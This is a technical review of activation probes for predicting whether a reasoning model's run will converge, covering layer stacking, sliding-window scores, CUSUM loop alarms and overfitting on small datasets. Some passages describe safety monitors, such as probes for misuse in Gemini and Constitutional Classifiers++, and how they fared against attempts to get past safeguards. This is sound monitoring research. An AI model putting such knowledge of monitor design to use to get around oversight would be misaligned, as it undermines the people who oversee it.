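Beaglehole and colleagues compared combined layers with the best single layer on four hallucination tasks, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. HaluEval and FAVA test whether a text contains a hallucination. The "general" version of HaluEval applies directions learned from question answering to other kinds of text. The HaluEval-Wild task is to sort user queries that are likely to provoke hallucinations into six categories. The table gives accuracies for logistic regression and for recursive feature machines (RFMs), a nonlinear method that repeatedly re-estimates which directions in the activation matter. The combined version uses the same method in both stages.

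| Task | Logistic, best layer | Logistic, combined | RFM, best layer | RFM, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 92.8% | 93.5% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 71.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| FAVA | 57.8% | 61.4% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 67.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 64.5% |

Combining layers helped on three tasks and hurt on the fourth, with both methods. Results for FAVA and HaluEval-Wild varied by about 3 to 6 points between random splits of the data, so the differences on those two datasets are uncertain. The gains on HaluEval are small but much larger than the variation between splits.

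The 10.8-point jump on the general task probably overstates what logistic regression gained from the extra layers. Its single-layer classifier had an F1 score of only 0.244 on that task. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a score this low alongside 71% accuracy suggests that the classifier rarely flagged anything. A second stage that only moved the cut-off could have improved the accuracy a lot without changing the AUC. Linear regression, which had a more normal single-layer F1 score of 0.617, gained 5.4 points on the same task, and the RFM gained 1.7.

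A nonlinear probe on one layer also did at least as well as logistic regression on all layers in three of the four tasks. If that held for convergence, the gains from using an MLP and from using several layers might overlap, in which case their sum would overstate the combined gain.

Both HaluEval tasks had more than a thousand training examples and involved detecting a property of a finished text. Predicting convergence is harder because there are far fewer examples and the outcome may be thousands of tokens away. Since combining layers can lower accuracy even on the easier kind of task, it may also do so when predicting convergence.

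*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* is closer in subject, since its probe uses a reasoning model's activations to predict whether the final response will be harmful. The probe has the stacking formula given above, with a three-layer MLP at each layer. Unlike in ordinary stacking, the MLPs and the weights α are trained together. The researchers skipped the early layers and used every second layer after that, reasoning that neighbouring layers often contain similar information. For a model with 32 layers, that left the 12 odd-numbered layers from 9 to 31. The complete probes have between 46 and 86 million parameters, far too many to train on a dataset of 200 runs.

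The paper claims that this combined probe reliably matches single-layer probes and slightly outperforms them, but the detailed results it cites in support list only single layers. In those results, probes that pooled over the prompt and the response performed similarly at every layer from 8 to 24, with AUCs between 0.936 and 0.952.

Only one model in the study, a distilled Llama, has that number of layers. Elsewhere in the paper, its combined probe scored between 0.915 and 0.971, depending on the training data. The best single layer's score falls within this range, so the published figures aren't enough to confirm that combining layers helps.

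A more convincing advantage is that the researchers didn't have to pick a layer for each task. This could matter for convergence too, because the AUC of 0.608 comes from the best of 28 layers and is probably somewhat inflated by that choice. A fixed average over layers chosen in advance would avoid this inflation, and its AUC might well be lower than 0.608 but more trustworthy.

### Choosing what to read

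A researcher can also avoid the search by fixing one good location in advance. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations on vision and language models. They probed each layer's output and also points inside the layer, such as the attention module and the small feed-forward network that follows it. Choosing both the layer and the point within it improved accuracy much more than choosing the layer alone.

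For language models, they recommend reading the rescaled activation just before the feed-forward network, in the layer 60% of the way through the model. On average, this gave 86% of the improvement that the best location gave over the usual practice of reading the final layer's output. They chose the best location using test results, so its improvement is an upper limit that may not be reachable in practice.

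Their numbering puts this location in layer 16 of a 28-layer model. By coincidence, Oladri and colleagues used layer 16 as their default for the checkpoint sweep, but they read activations at the layer level and didn't compare locations within it. Reading the recommended location instead would keep the probe at 3,584 weights, so it would take less compute than adding layers. However, the study that recommended it used ordinary classification tasks and probes that averaged over all tokens, so the recommendation may not apply to a single token of unfinished reasoning.

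Oladri and colleagues recorded all 28 layers at token 150 (and only layer 16 at the other checkpoints), so layer combinations can be tested there with existing data. A sensible first step is to measure how strongly the held-out scores of different layers correlate, since the formula for averaging then gives a rough forecast of the gain. If layers 16, 20 and 24 correlate at 0.9, there is little point in going further. If they correlate at 0.5 and have similar AUCs, a plain average of a few widely spaced layers is worth trying before any learned combination. Even at 0.5, the forecast gain in AUC is 0.02 to 0.04, less than the ±0.08 by which layer 20's own AUC varied between folds.

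## Combining readings over a sliding window

Oladri and colleagues' third suggestion is to combine readings from several moments of a run. Keeping the linear probe and combining only its scores at successive checkpoints adds no weights to fit. Joining the nine layer-16 activations from their sweep into one long input would require 32,256 weights.

### Six ways to combine scores

Let x_t be the score that a probe gives at reading t, with a high score meaning that the run looks likely to fail. The mean of a window of the last M readings is

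m_t = (x_t + x_{t−1} + … + x_{t−M+1}) / M

An exponential moving average (EMA) has no fixed window. It gives the newest reading a weight of α and shrinks the weight of every earlier one at each step:

e_t = αx_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1}

The maximum of rolling means is the highest value that m_t has reached so far, and the cumulative maximum is the highest single score so far. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the last M readings, which for M = 3 is (x_t − x_{t−2})/2. A cumulative-sum alarm (CUSUM) adds up how far the scores exceed a reference value r, without letting the total fall below zero:

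S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r)

The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. The table applies all six to the same series, with M = 3, α = 0.5 and r = 0.4. The EMA starts at the first score.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Window mean | – | – | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EMA | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
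| Maximum of rolling means | – | – | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope | – | – | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The series has a single spike at reading 2 and rises steadily from reading 3 on. The cumulative maximum jumps at the spike and then stays flat during the rise. With h = 0.5, the CUSUM alarm does not trigger at the spike but triggers at reading 6. If the last three scores were reversed, the window mean would still be 0.60, but the slope would be −0.2 instead of 0.2.

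### What a flat curve suggests

A sliding window could help by averaging out noise that differs from token to token, by detecting a change during the run, or by accumulating new evidence as the model writes. In the layer-16 sweep, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.561 and 0.615 from token 50 to token 300, which fits averaging out noise better than the other two explanations.

If many failing runs began to look different somewhere in that stretch, the probe should do clearly better after the change than before it. But its scores at any two checkpoints differ by at most 0.054, which is less than the variation between folds at a single checkpoint. The work on looping also suggests little change in that stretch, since most loops start much later.

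New evidence should raise the curve too. If each of the nine checkpoints had an AUC of 0.59 and added evidence independent of the rest, together they would reach an AUC of about 0.75. If the model carried the earlier evidence forward in a form the probe can read, the probe at the last checkpoint would get close to 0.75 by itself, but its actual AUC is lower. New evidence may still arrive, with each activation revealing only the latest part of it, in which case a window would recover what no single reading contains. The AUCs can't rule this out, but measuring the correlation between the checkpoints' scores on held-out runs would help.

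The remaining explanation is that every reading is a noisy measurement of roughly the same thing, perhaps the difficulty of the problem. If so, the formula for averaging layers also applies to checkpoints. Averaging nine checkpoints with an AUC of 0.59 each would give an AUC of about 0.605 if their scores correlate at 0.7 and about 0.62 if they correlate at 0.5. Checkpoints may well correlate less than layers do, because all layers at token 150 are affected by whatever is peculiar to that token. But even at a correlation of 0.5, the predicted AUC is hardly different from the 0.615 of the best single checkpoint.

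Waiting for more readings uses few extra tokens compared with the length of a run. A mean over all nine checkpoints is ready at token 300 instead of token 150, so stopping a run that won't finish saves 9,700 of its 10,000 tokens instead of 9,850. A mean over the 16 tokens ending at token 150 adds no delay. If the probe measures the problem's difficulty, a mean over the prompt tokens would be ready even earlier.

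Delay matters more when the aim is to react to a change. A mean over a window of M readings lags by (M − 1)/2 readings on average, and an EMA lags by (1 − α)/α. A 16-token mean therefore lags by 7.5 tokens, and an EMA with α = 0.5 lags by one. A mean over nine checkpoints spread evenly from token 50 to token 300 lags by 125 tokens, which is short compared with a loop that runs to the ceiling.

Averaging can also hide a brief signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies change-detection theory to false statements in a model's output, cites a finding that the first token of such a statement is detectable with an AUC near 0.8, but the following tokens with an AUC near 0.5. Averaging over the whole statement would therefore mostly add noise. The theory also sets a minimum average delay for any detector, 1.3 tokens in this case, and the paper's learned detector takes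 much longer.

### Pooling and trajectories in seven reasoning models

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz et al.) provides the most detailed evidence on probe scores over time, covering seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When predicting a harmful response, probes that read only the last token had an average AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for average pooling over all tokens and 0.925 for max pooling. The last-token probe was the worst of the three in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

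Much of that gap comes from a mismatch between training and testing. Three of the four kinds of training data came from existing safety datasets, with some of the text inserted into a fixed template, but the probes were tested on the models' own reasoning. The last token of a template has little in common with the last token of a chain of thought. Probes trained on the models' own outputs, as a convergence probe would be, had an average AUC of 0.855 with the last token and 0.960 with maximums. That gain of 0.105 is still large, but harmfulness often shows in particular words of the request or the reasoning, and a maximum can preserve the signal from those words. Nobody has found comparable words for convergence.

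The maximum here is not the cumulative maximum of the scores defined above. Chrabąszcz and colleagues first pass each activation through an MLP φ, then take the maximum of each output coordinate separately:

u_t = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(h_t))

s_t = w · u_t + b

The coordinates of u_t never decrease, but some weights in w are negative, so the score can fall after a spike.

They also measured how much unpooled readings fluctuate. The last-token probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. This is direct evidence of noise that a window could average out, though it comes from probes for a different property. A mean over all readings so far barely responds to new ones, since at token 2,000 a new reading gets a weight of only 1/2,000. A sliding window avoids this by dropping old readings, and an EMA by gradually reducing their weight.

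Besides pooling, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether the shape of the whole trajectory is informative. They described each trajectory by 55 features, such as its slope, its variance, its largest fall from a peak and how often it crosses its own mean. They then trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on these features and compared it with the pooled probe's final score.

To predict mathematical errors, they trained the forest on six of the seven problem categories in the MATH dataset and tested it on the seventh. The features raised the AUC by 0.063 on average and helped in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category. This comparison favours the forest, which was trained on labelled results from MATH, while the probe was trained on templates built on a different dataset. Some of the gain may come from the additional labels rather than the shape of the trajectory.

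The benefit mostly disappeared when the forest was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, or vice versa. Five of the seven models showed no gain in either direction. The two Gemma models improved by 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K, where their pooled probes had been the weakest. AUCs on that dataset were as low as 0.31, well below chance, which left a lot of room for improvement.

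Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the benefit of reading more of the reasoning depends on whether position is measured in tokens or as a percentage of the run. When they counted tokens, the prediction of harm was flat beyond about 1,000 tokens, while the prediction of mathematical errors was still improving at 4,000. When they used percentages, the prediction of mathematical errors was already close to its best after the first 5% of the reasoning, while the prediction of harm kept improving as the models wrote more. They attribute this reversal to the lengths of the mathematical runs, which vary sixfold. A monitor can't use percentages during a run because the run's total length isn't known until it ends.

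A trajectory cut at 5% may also reveal how long the run will be, because the cut comes later in longer runs and features such as the slope per token depend on the number of readings. Long runs are more often wrong, so this alone could raise the AUC. It would invalidate a test on convergence, where the length of a run nearly determines its label. Such tests should cut every run after the same number of tokens.

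The choice of features seems to matter little. A small convolutional network, which learns its own patterns from the trajectory, did slightly worse overall than the hand-built features. On Aegis, a safety dataset new to both methods, the features led by 0.034 for one model and 0.007 for another, and were practically tied with the network for two more. A public library of 22 general-purpose time-series features did about as well as the 55 hand-built ones. But the forest needed a few thousand trajectories before its performance levelled off, so a single simple operation such as a mean is safer with 200 runs.

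### A learned stopping rule

A researcher can train a network to learn which information to keep from earlier readings, instead of choosing an operation in advance. Liu and Wang did this with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a running summary with each new input. It receives the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence and estimates the probability that the model can stop reasoning. Reasoning ends once that probability reaches a threshold chosen on validation data.

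The training labels come from the model's own answers. Liu and Wang find the first sentence after which the model's answer matches its final answer and no longer changes. They label that sentence and all later ones 1, and all earlier ones 0, so they don't need to know the correct answer. These are the results for the distilled 7B model used in the convergence experiment:

| Task | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule | Tokens saved |
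|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 11.6% | 12.6% | 46.2% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 12.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 89.0% | 27.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 11.0% |

The main comparison doesn't include a classifier that reads only the current sentence, so it is unclear how much the memory contributes. It includes a simpler rule that also uses several readings and stops when the model gives the same answer after a fixed number of consecutive sentences. On AIME 2024, that rule saved 87.4% of the tokens but cut the 7B model's accuracy from 56.7% to 13.3%. Agreement between successive readings evidently isn't enough on hard problems, where a model can give the same premature answer several times in a row. The learned rule has no reported result on AIME.

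To predict whether a run will converge, the network would also need different labels. Every run in the training data contains at least one sentence labelled 1, because the last answer always matches itself, so the network never learns that some runs should be abandoned. Labelling every sentence with its run's outcome would fix this without changing the network's architecture.

### When the easy runs drop out

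Following a probe over a longer stretch of reasoning is a problem because runs that have finished no longer provide readings, as *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* illustrates. David, its author, had Qwen3-8B solve 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard, and trained linear probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. The AUC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, stayed around 0.8 up to about token 100, and then declined.

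By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 runs were left, and they came disproportionately from the hard problems. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant. David concludes that the decline reflects the changing set of runs rather than a fading signal.

His figures show how strong this effect can be. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on whether a problem is easy or hard would have an AUC of about 0.77. If all the easy runs finished first, the remaining runs would all have the same score and the AUC would drop to 0.5, although no run's score had changed.

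David's probes may be closer to predicting convergence than their labels suggest. He capped the runs at 512 tokens, so the 566 runs that reached the cap had presumably not finished. If most of these are among the model's roughly 620 wrong answers, the probes were largely predicting whether a run would end within 512 tokens. Such a tight limit mostly separates short solutions from long ones, so an AUC of 0.84 isn't a realistic target for AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

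The convergence sweep almost certainly avoids the survivor effect because it stops at token 300, when hardly any run on an AIME problem has finished. A window extending to token 5,000 would be affected, because by then the quick successes have finished and the remaining runs that will converge are the slow ones, which probably look more like failures. AUC could then fall just because the comparison has become harder. Evaluating every checkpoint on only the runs still going at the last checkpoint keeps the set constant, but the result then applies only to long runs. David made a similar check on long chains and found that the early AUC stayed above 0.84.

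### Windows in production monitors

Companies already run probes over many tokens to detect misuse of their models. Misuse is easier to define than convergence, because the harmful content is somewhere in the text, but the engineering problems are similar.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on much longer prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares pooling over all tokens with taking the highest value of an EMA (α = 0.5) or of a rolling 10-token mean. The last column is a weighted average of nine kinds of error, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts.

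| Probe | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention, all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest 10-token mean | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |

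Pooling over the whole text dilutes a short attack in a long prompt so much that the probe almost never detects it. Taking the highest window value fixes this, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each window had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the windows were independent, 100 windows would produce at least one false alarm in 9.5% of texts, and 1,000 would do so in 63%. Successive windows are not independent, so the real increase is smaller. Still, a monitor that checks a 10,000-token run every 100 tokens needs a much stricter threshold than a probe that makes one prediction at token 150.

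In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe for detecting dangerous content while Anthropic's Claude models are writing. During training, they average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens before computing the loss, so that one odd token can't make a harmless conversation look harmful. In operation, they use an exponential moving average (EMA) because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

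They also change how much each token counts during training. The label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may start out harmless, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that harmless start a low score. They therefore weight each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the averaged score at that token and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low averaged scores then hardly affect the loss. On about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get around the safeguards, the probe with neither change missed the most attacks. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best.

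Labels for convergence have the same defect, since a run that ends in a loop may be normal for thousands of tokens. The weighted loss would suit a probe meant to detect the start of the loop, but would be less suited to early prediction, because the probe could reach a low loss by responding only once the failure is obvious, even if it missed a faint signal at token 150.

### Alarms for reasoning loops

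Duan and colleagues' loop alarm is the most direct use of a sliding window to detect a failure like non-convergence. It keeps a CUSUM running total, where x is a linear score of each sentence's average last-layer activation. They set r to the average score of normal runs and h to a fraction of the highest total seen in 50 normal runs. The alarm goes off only if the total stays above h for several sentences in a row. It covers loops of repeated statements but not of repeated digits, which some calculations require.

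Requiring the total to stay high reduced false alarms from 51% to 29% of normal runs, averaged over the eight models tested, but it also reduced the share of loops caught in advance from 81% to 73%. For the distilled 7B model, the requirement lowered the false-alarm rate from 44% to 24% but delayed warnings by about 200 tokens on average.

A false-alarm rate of 29% is still high, and the choice of r may be partly responsible. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the classical form of CUSUM, which adds up log-likelihood ratios:

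Z_i = log(f₁(x_i) / f₀(x_i))

Here f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of the readings before and after the change. If both are Gaussian with the same variance, this is equivalent to setting r halfway between their averages. The scores of a normal run then fall below r on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. If r were instead set to the average score of a normal run, chance fluctuations would make the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of readings, because it can't go below zero. Long normal runs would then tend to set off the alarm.

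That paper applies the method to entropy and looks for the opposite change, from uncertain to confident reasoning. An alarm there means the model can stop because it has probably settled on an answer. The same method could therefore end both finished and stuck runs, but the two alarms need to be interpreted differently because entropy also falls when a model is looping.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) deals with small models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. It combines uncertainty, repetition and changes in entropy into a window score, and adjusts the score for position in the text so that normal changes over a long run don't add up to an alarm. After an alarm, the system goes back to an estimated point before the trouble began and regenerates the text with different sampling settings. A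 false alarm then leads to some repeated work but doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer, so such a system can tolerate more false alarms than one that abandons the run.

The paper calls its method "CUSUM-shaped" because its threshold is set from experience and does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. The classical guarantees assume that the distributions before and after the change are known, and usually that readings are independent. Scores from successive sentences of a chain of thought satisfy neither assumption, so a convergence alarm would also need its threshold set on complete runs held out from training.

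An early convergence probe's average score over the first 300 tokens could set the starting value of the alarm's CUSUM total, so that a run that already looked risky would need less evidence of a loop later to trigger the alarm. Because the probe's AUC is near 0.6, its score would have to change the starting value only slightly.

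## Overfitting when there are only a few hundred runs

In five-fold cross-validation on 200 runs, each probe trains on about 160 of them, roughly 99 that converged and 61 that didn't. The linear probe of Oladri and colleagues has far more than 160 parameters, and most versions of their three proposals would add more.

| Probe | Numbers to fit | Per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer, one token | 3,585 | 22 |
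| Attention, one head, one layer | 7,169 | 45 |
| Linear, nine checkpoints joined | 32,257 | 202 |
| Linear, 28 layers joined | 100,353 | 627 |
| MLP with 64 hidden units, one layer, one token | 229,505 | 1,434 |
| Second stage over 28 layer scores | 29 | 0.2 |

The MLP has 64 × 3,584 weights into the hidden units, 64 hidden biases, 64 output weights and one output bias. The second stage is built on 28 linear probes, each with its own 3,585 parameters.

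### A linear probe can already memorise 160 runs

With enough coordinates, a linear probe can reproduce any labels on its training runs, including random ones. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 exactly how many labellings are within its reach. For p points in n dimensions, the theorem as stated in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives

N = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1)]

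The probe's constant b acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so n is the number of coordinates plus one.

In the earlier example, a run converges when two features have the same sign. The four combinations of signs are the corners of a square, so p is 4, n is 3 and N is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Linear probes can therefore reproduce 14 of the 16 ways to label the four points. The two exceptions are "converges when the signs agree" and "converges when the signs differ".

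When p is no larger than n, the sum includes every possible term, so N equals 2^p, the number of possible labellings. With 160 runs and n = 3,585, there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ labellings, and for each of them some linear probe gets every training run right. A linear probe could therefore fit the matching-signs pattern on 160 runs by using accidental differences in the other coordinates, but it would then fail on new runs. This means a perfect score on the training runs doesn't show whether a probe is flexible enough to represent the pattern.

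The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which here means that the 160 activations are linearly independent. According to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021), points drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and might effectively occupy a smaller space. But *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out that the theorem also holds within a subspace, so the probe could still memorise everything unless the activations filled fewer than 159 dimensions.

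This problem would persist with a few thousand runs. In high dimensions, random labels usually remain separable until the number of points reaches about twice the number of dimensions. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives this threshold from the same theorem. For this probe, the threshold is about 7,000 runs.

### What the penalty decides

Many different weight vectors fit the training runs perfectly, and they can disagree completely about a new run. Something other than the training labels has to choose between them. In logistic regression, this is usually a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

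½(w₁² + … + w₃₅₈₄²) + C × total loss

where the total loss adds up −ln of the probability that the probe gave to each run's actual outcome. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. Oladri and colleagues set C to 1.0.

Whether C = 1.0 regularises strongly or weakly depends on the scale of the activations, since multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect as multiplying C by 100. Suppose the coordinates are unrelated to each other and rescaled to a variance of 1, and the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. By a rough calculation, a probe with C = 1.0 would still memorise the labels almost completely, giving the actual outcome of a typical training run a probability of about 99.8%. That probability falls to 93% with C = 0.01 and to 54% with C = 0.0001.

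The overconfidence itself doesn't lower the AUC, which depends on the direction of the weight vector. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of a difference-of-means probe, which often classifies fairly well.

At intermediate strengths, the penalty makes the probe rely more on directions in which the activations vary a lot. To get a score of 3 from a coordinate that is usually near ±1, the probe needs a weight of 3, which adds 4.5 to the penalty. If the coordinate is usually near ±0.1, the weight has to be 30, which adds 450. This suppresses many accidental patterns, but it would also suppress a real convergence signal in a direction with little variation.

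### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

With a penalty of this kind, the best weight vector is always a combination of the training activations:

w = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₁₆₀h₁₆₀

Any part of w at right angles to all the training activations would increase the penalty without changing a single training score. So the probe really fits 160 numbers and a constant, whether the input has 3,584 coordinates or 100,352. Joining all 28 layers doesn't add any more numbers α. It only changes how the probe measures the similarity between a new run and each training run, which becomes the sum of the similarities at the separate layers. (Layers with larger activations dominate this sum unless the researcher rescales them.)

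The same argument applies to each hidden unit of an MLP trained with such a penalty, so it leaves 64 × 160 = 10,240 numbers for the first layer. That is far fewer than 229,505 but still 64 times as many as the linear probe has.

Bakker and Louizos provide the closest comparison on a small dataset. They had six instruction-tuned models respond to 1,000 prompts from each of two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and used a separate classifier to label the responses as safe or unsafe. The probes learned to predict the label from activations averaged over the response, with 600 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. These are the average AUCs:

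| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| MLP with 64 hidden units, one layer | 0.925 | 0.835 |
| Linear, all layers joined | 0.961 | 0.892 |
| MLP with 64 hidden units, all layers joined | 0.847 | 0.729 |

For the largest models, the all-layer linear probe had 131,072 weights, more than 200 for each training prompt, yet it did about as well as the single-layer linear probe. The MLP scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the linear probe on one layer and 0.11 to 0.16 lower on all layers. If overfitting depended only on the number of parameters, the all-layer linear probe should have overfit nearly as much as the MLP on one layer.

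The difference between 600 prompts and 160 runs matters less than the totals suggest, because few of the prompts led to unsafe responses. Unsafe responses made up 2.0% to 12.2% of the BeaverTails responses, depending on the model, or about 12 to 73 training examples. Toxic-chat had about 52 to 68. By comparison, a training fold in the convergence experiment has 61 failures.

The MLPs already had a mild penalty, and training stopped when the validation loss no longer improved. Better settings might still have narrowed the gap. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the all-layer MLP may need different regularisation, but say they didn't isolate the cause. In a related test, they transferred MLPs between models and varied the penalty, the number of hidden units and the use of dropout. The AUC changed by only about 0.02.

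In the same study, attention probes fell clearly behind mean pooling only on the anchored features, which are angular distances to reference examples. An attention probe has to learn which tokens to use as well as how to classify them, and a few unsafe examples give it little to learn from. Giving the rarer class more weight during training helped a lot, and a stronger penalty helped slightly, but neither closed the gap. The same reweighting didn't help the linear probes overall. Convergence labels are much less imbalanced, with 38% of runs failing under greedy decoding, so this problem should be mild.

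### How much more data could help

A simple model shows how estimation error lowers the AUC and how quickly more runs would restore it. Suppose activations vary equally in k independent directions and the researcher trains a difference-of-means probe. Let D be the separation between converged and non-converged runs with perfect weights, measured in standard deviations like the d′ used earlier, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of converged and non-converged training runs. On new runs the separation is then approximately

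d′ ≈ D² / √(D² + k(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

The second term under the root is noise from estimating the two averages, and it grows with the number of directions in which activations vary. For each k, the table uses the value of D that gives the probe an AUC of 0.61 with 160 training runs. Larger training sets keep the same 62–38 proportion.

| Directions (k) | 160 runs | 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs | Unlimited |
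|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

These values are calculated and assume that the 0.61 is real. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so there is no simple way to look up the right row. But if the effective number of directions is in the hundreds, more data could improve the existing linear probe by 0.1 or more, which is more than any of the three proposals seems likely to add. Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUC of 0.701 from a linear probe trained on 598 AIME problems, which would be consistent with this, though that probe predicted correctness.

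The formula also helps explain a result for very rare outcomes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with 1 to 10 positive examples. It compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the average AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

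With five positives and five negatives, 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ is 0.4, and raising the negatives to 1,750 halves it to 0.2. With 100 positives, the extra negatives also cut the noise by nearly half, but the noise is already small compared with a strong signal. In the convergence experiment, adding 1,000 converged runs and no failures to a training fold would reduce the noise term by about a third. After that, only more failures would reduce it much further.

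The paper's title is too optimistic when applied to predicting convergence. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is easy for a modern model to detect, and they kept only emails that the model classified correctly. A handful of examples can be enough to find a strong signal but useless for finding one that barely beats chance. The benefit of extra negatives was also inconsistent on a second spam dataset. Attention probes had lower AUCs when negatives greatly outnumbered positives, which agrees with the difficulty Bakker and Louizos report.

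The rarity of failures will matter more if someone trains a convergence probe under ordinary sampling. Duan and colleagues observed two loops in 30 AIME problems. At that rate, 1,000 runs would contain about 67 failures, hardly more than one training fold contains now.

### Choosing between classifiers with little data

A researcher could try all the proposals and keep whichever does best on held-out runs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied this strategy on 113 classification datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. They trained five kinds of classifier on activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and MLPs with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 units. They tried ten settings for each kind, chose the classifier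 with the highest validation AUC, and measured its performance on separate test data.

Logistic regression was most often the best method with the full training sets. With very small training sets, most of the methods tied at a perfect validation AUC, which made validation useless for choosing among them.

No probe for convergence comes near a perfect score, but the validation scores are too noisy to rank the candidates. For training sets of more than 128 examples, Kantamneni and colleagues set aside 20% for validation. With 160 runs, that would be 32, of which about 20 converged and 12 did not. The AUC of a weak probe on so few runs has a standard error of about 0.11. Cross-validation within the 160 runs reduces this to about 0.05 but requires training every candidate several times. If the true difference between a linear probe and an MLP were 0.02, cross-validation would still pick the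 better one only slightly more often than chance.

Adding candidate probes to choose from can make the result worse. Kantamneni and colleagues added probes based on sparse autoencoders, which re-describe an activation as a combination of a small number of learned features, hoping these would be especially helpful when data were scarce. With large training sets, they chose one of the new probes by validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce data, adding the new probes gave no meaningful improvement at any training-set size.

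### Remedies and their costs

Strengthening the penalty is the easiest remedy. Bakker and Louizos tried three values of C for all-layer linear probes that predicted the right answer to multiple-choice questions, trained on about 470 to 600 examples. Strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.01 raised the AUC by 0.001 to 0.015 in all six versions of the task. Too strong a penalty rarely ruins a linear probe, because the probe approaches a difference-of-means probe as the penalty grows. But a strong enough penalty shrinks both layers of an MLP to zero, after which every run gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

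Dimension reduction gives the probe fewer inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu joined activations from three token positions into 10,752 coordinates and reduced them to 128 before training linear and MLP probes. With 50 principal components, a linear convergence probe would have 51 parameters to fit, and an MLP with 64 hidden units would have 3,329.

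PCA ignores the outcome, so it may discard the directions that predict it. Kantamneni and colleagues may have run into this problem on a test of physical common sense. A probe on the full activation of the last token had an AUC of 0.885, but when they instead joined the top 20 components of every token, the AUC fell to 0.541. The reduction may have removed the signal, or joining so many tokens may have led to overfitting.

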